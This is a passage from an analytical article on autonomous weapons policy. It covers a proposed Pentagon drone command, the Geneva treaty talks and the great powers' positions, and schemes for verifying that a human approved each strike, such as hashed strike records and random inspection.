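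The command needs approval from Congress, and the Senate committee's draft would permit one of this kind. The officials in charge wrote in a 30 November memo that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has. They added that the command already has an officially approved mission, which includes building large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons and "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more to destroy a drone than the drone cost.

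A specialised command could improve human control. The Pentagon has asked the services to create careers in robotics, and people who spend years with these systems will know their faults better than an infantry officer who receives a drone a week before battle. They could also run realistic tests and report what went wrong. But a headquarters whose success depends on fielding many machines quickly has a reason to see human approval as an obstacle. If an operator must confirm every attack, a force of 10,000 drones needs many operators. The mission statement quoted in the memo doesn't mention human judgment, so a commander who wanted to slow down to preserve it would have to find support elsewhere in Pentagon policy.

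### The talks in Geneva

Even a strict American law would bind only American forces, and whether militaries delegate decisions to AI depends on what both sides do. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as blinding lasers and some mines. The UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026, but states have not met that goal.

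In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. They gave the group until their review conference in November 2026 to report. Both the group and the conference work by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement. Even if they agreed on a protocol, it would bind only the states that joined it.

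The experts' working text would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use in accordance with the law of war, and regulate the others. A 2025 version requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" is the British term, "judgement" is the American one, and "control" is the word that campaigners for meaningful human control most wanted. The wording makes agreement easier, but each army would still decide for itself what the context calls for.

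The United States has long argued that existing law is enough and that states should agree on good practice without a treaty. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and opposes a binding agreement. In late 2025, more than 150 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution urging them to complete the work. Both countries voted against it, although the United States had supported similar resolutions in the two previous years.

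China has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper, its diplomats listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it operates without any human control for its entire mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn to go beyond what people expect of it. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A swarm that chose its own human targets would fall outside the definition if an officer could recall it. China could therefore sign such a ban and keep building most of the kinds of autonomous weapons its rivals are building.

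States that want stronger limits on autonomous weapons could write a treaty without the great powers, as they did for landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and it made landmines much less acceptable, even to some states that never signed. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave, because they feared an attack by Russia, which had used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia hadn't joined would put these countries under the same pressure.

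### Checking whether a person decided

The main objection to all of these rules is that outsiders can't tell whether a human decided to strike, because the damage on the ground would look much the same either way. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating fighters, apparently without needing a data link between the drone and an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. According to Just Security, the manufacturer disputes this and says an operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

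Examining a captured drone can show what it is able to do, but not whether commanders use every ability it has. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous weapon that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets by itself. A commander may have switched that ability off, and an inspector who found it off couldn't rule out that someone would switch it on the next day. Nuclear missiles are easier to inspect because a new silo requires construction, not just a software update.

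One answer is to keep records that an army can't alter later. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed such a scheme in 2013. For every attack, the army would store what the operator saw, what the operator did and when. It would then calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one digit of the file, and deposit only the hash with an international body. The record itself would stay secret. In a dispute, the army could hand over the file, and inspectors could recalculate the hash to confirm that the file was the original.

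Inspectors wouldn't have to open every file. If a share *q* of the attacks had no human approval, and they opened *n* files at random, the chance of finding at least one such attack would be

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If 5 per cent of attacks had no approval, a random check of 50 files would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If the share were 1 per cent, the chance would fall to about 39 per cent.

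Inspectors can use a hash to confirm that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record was true to begin with. An army could have its software enter an approval under an officer's name, never deposit the records of its most embarrassing attacks, or refuse to open a file on the grounds that it would reveal intelligence sources. Inspectors might catch careless cheating, such as an officer who supposedly approved 400 strikes in exactly four seconds each, but they would have much more trouble detecting careful forgeries.

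The scheme is more useful within one country, where the people checking can interview officers, compare records with duty rosters and punish anyone who lies. It would also help identify approvals that are genuine but worthless. If the record showed that an officer spent 20 seconds on a name and opened no other evidence, a commander or a court would know how much her approval was worth. The Senate draft's requirement to keep data on target selection would partly achieve this, but the data would need to cover what the person did as well as what the software did.

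Incident reports could reveal faults that no single unit would recognise. In American civil aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can often avoid a penalty, and this has produced a large record of near misses. Without similar protection, an officer who nearly approved a strike on a school would have good reason to keep quiet. The reports must also reach the people who choose targets, unlike the 2019 note about the Minab site, which never reached them.

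Testing can settle some questions that records can't. An evaluator can cut a drone's radio link and see whether the drone turns back, or give officers files with planted errors and count how many they catch. Allies could watch one another's tests, which would matter if they had to fight using shared software. Rivals are unlikely to let each other watch, because tests of where a weapon is safe would also reveal where it fails.

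Another approach is to write rules about things that outsiders can see. The Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit the others by type of target, area and duration. Under such a rule, investigators wouldn't have to reconstruct what an operator was thinking. Drones repeatedly hunting down individual soldiers where jamming had cut every radio link would be strong but not conclusive evidence of a violation, since a pilot might have marked the soldier before the link failed or used an optical fibre. A rule forbidding autonomous attacks in towns, for example, would still be easier to check than one requiring appropriate judgment everywhere.

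States have sometimes kept agreements that nobody could verify. The ban on blinding laser weapons, adopted in 1995 under the same convention, has no inspections, and no army is known to have made such lasers a regular weapon. The ban on biological weapons has no inspections either, but the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme for years after joining. Armies gave up little by obeying the laser ban, because blinding lasers could do little that ordinary weapons couldn't. An army that expects heavy jamming, or thinks its rival has already delegated decisions to machines, has far more to gain from removing people from its own. A promise not to put AI in charge of nuclear launches looks more like the laser ban, because leaders have their own reasons to keep that decision.

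Rules between rival countries are most likely to last where breaking them brings little advantage or leaves visible evidence. Within a country, whether rules last depends largely on who is entitled to see the records. The Pentagon has not made its report on the Minab strike public, even though it has the targeting data, the messages and access to the officers who approved the attack.
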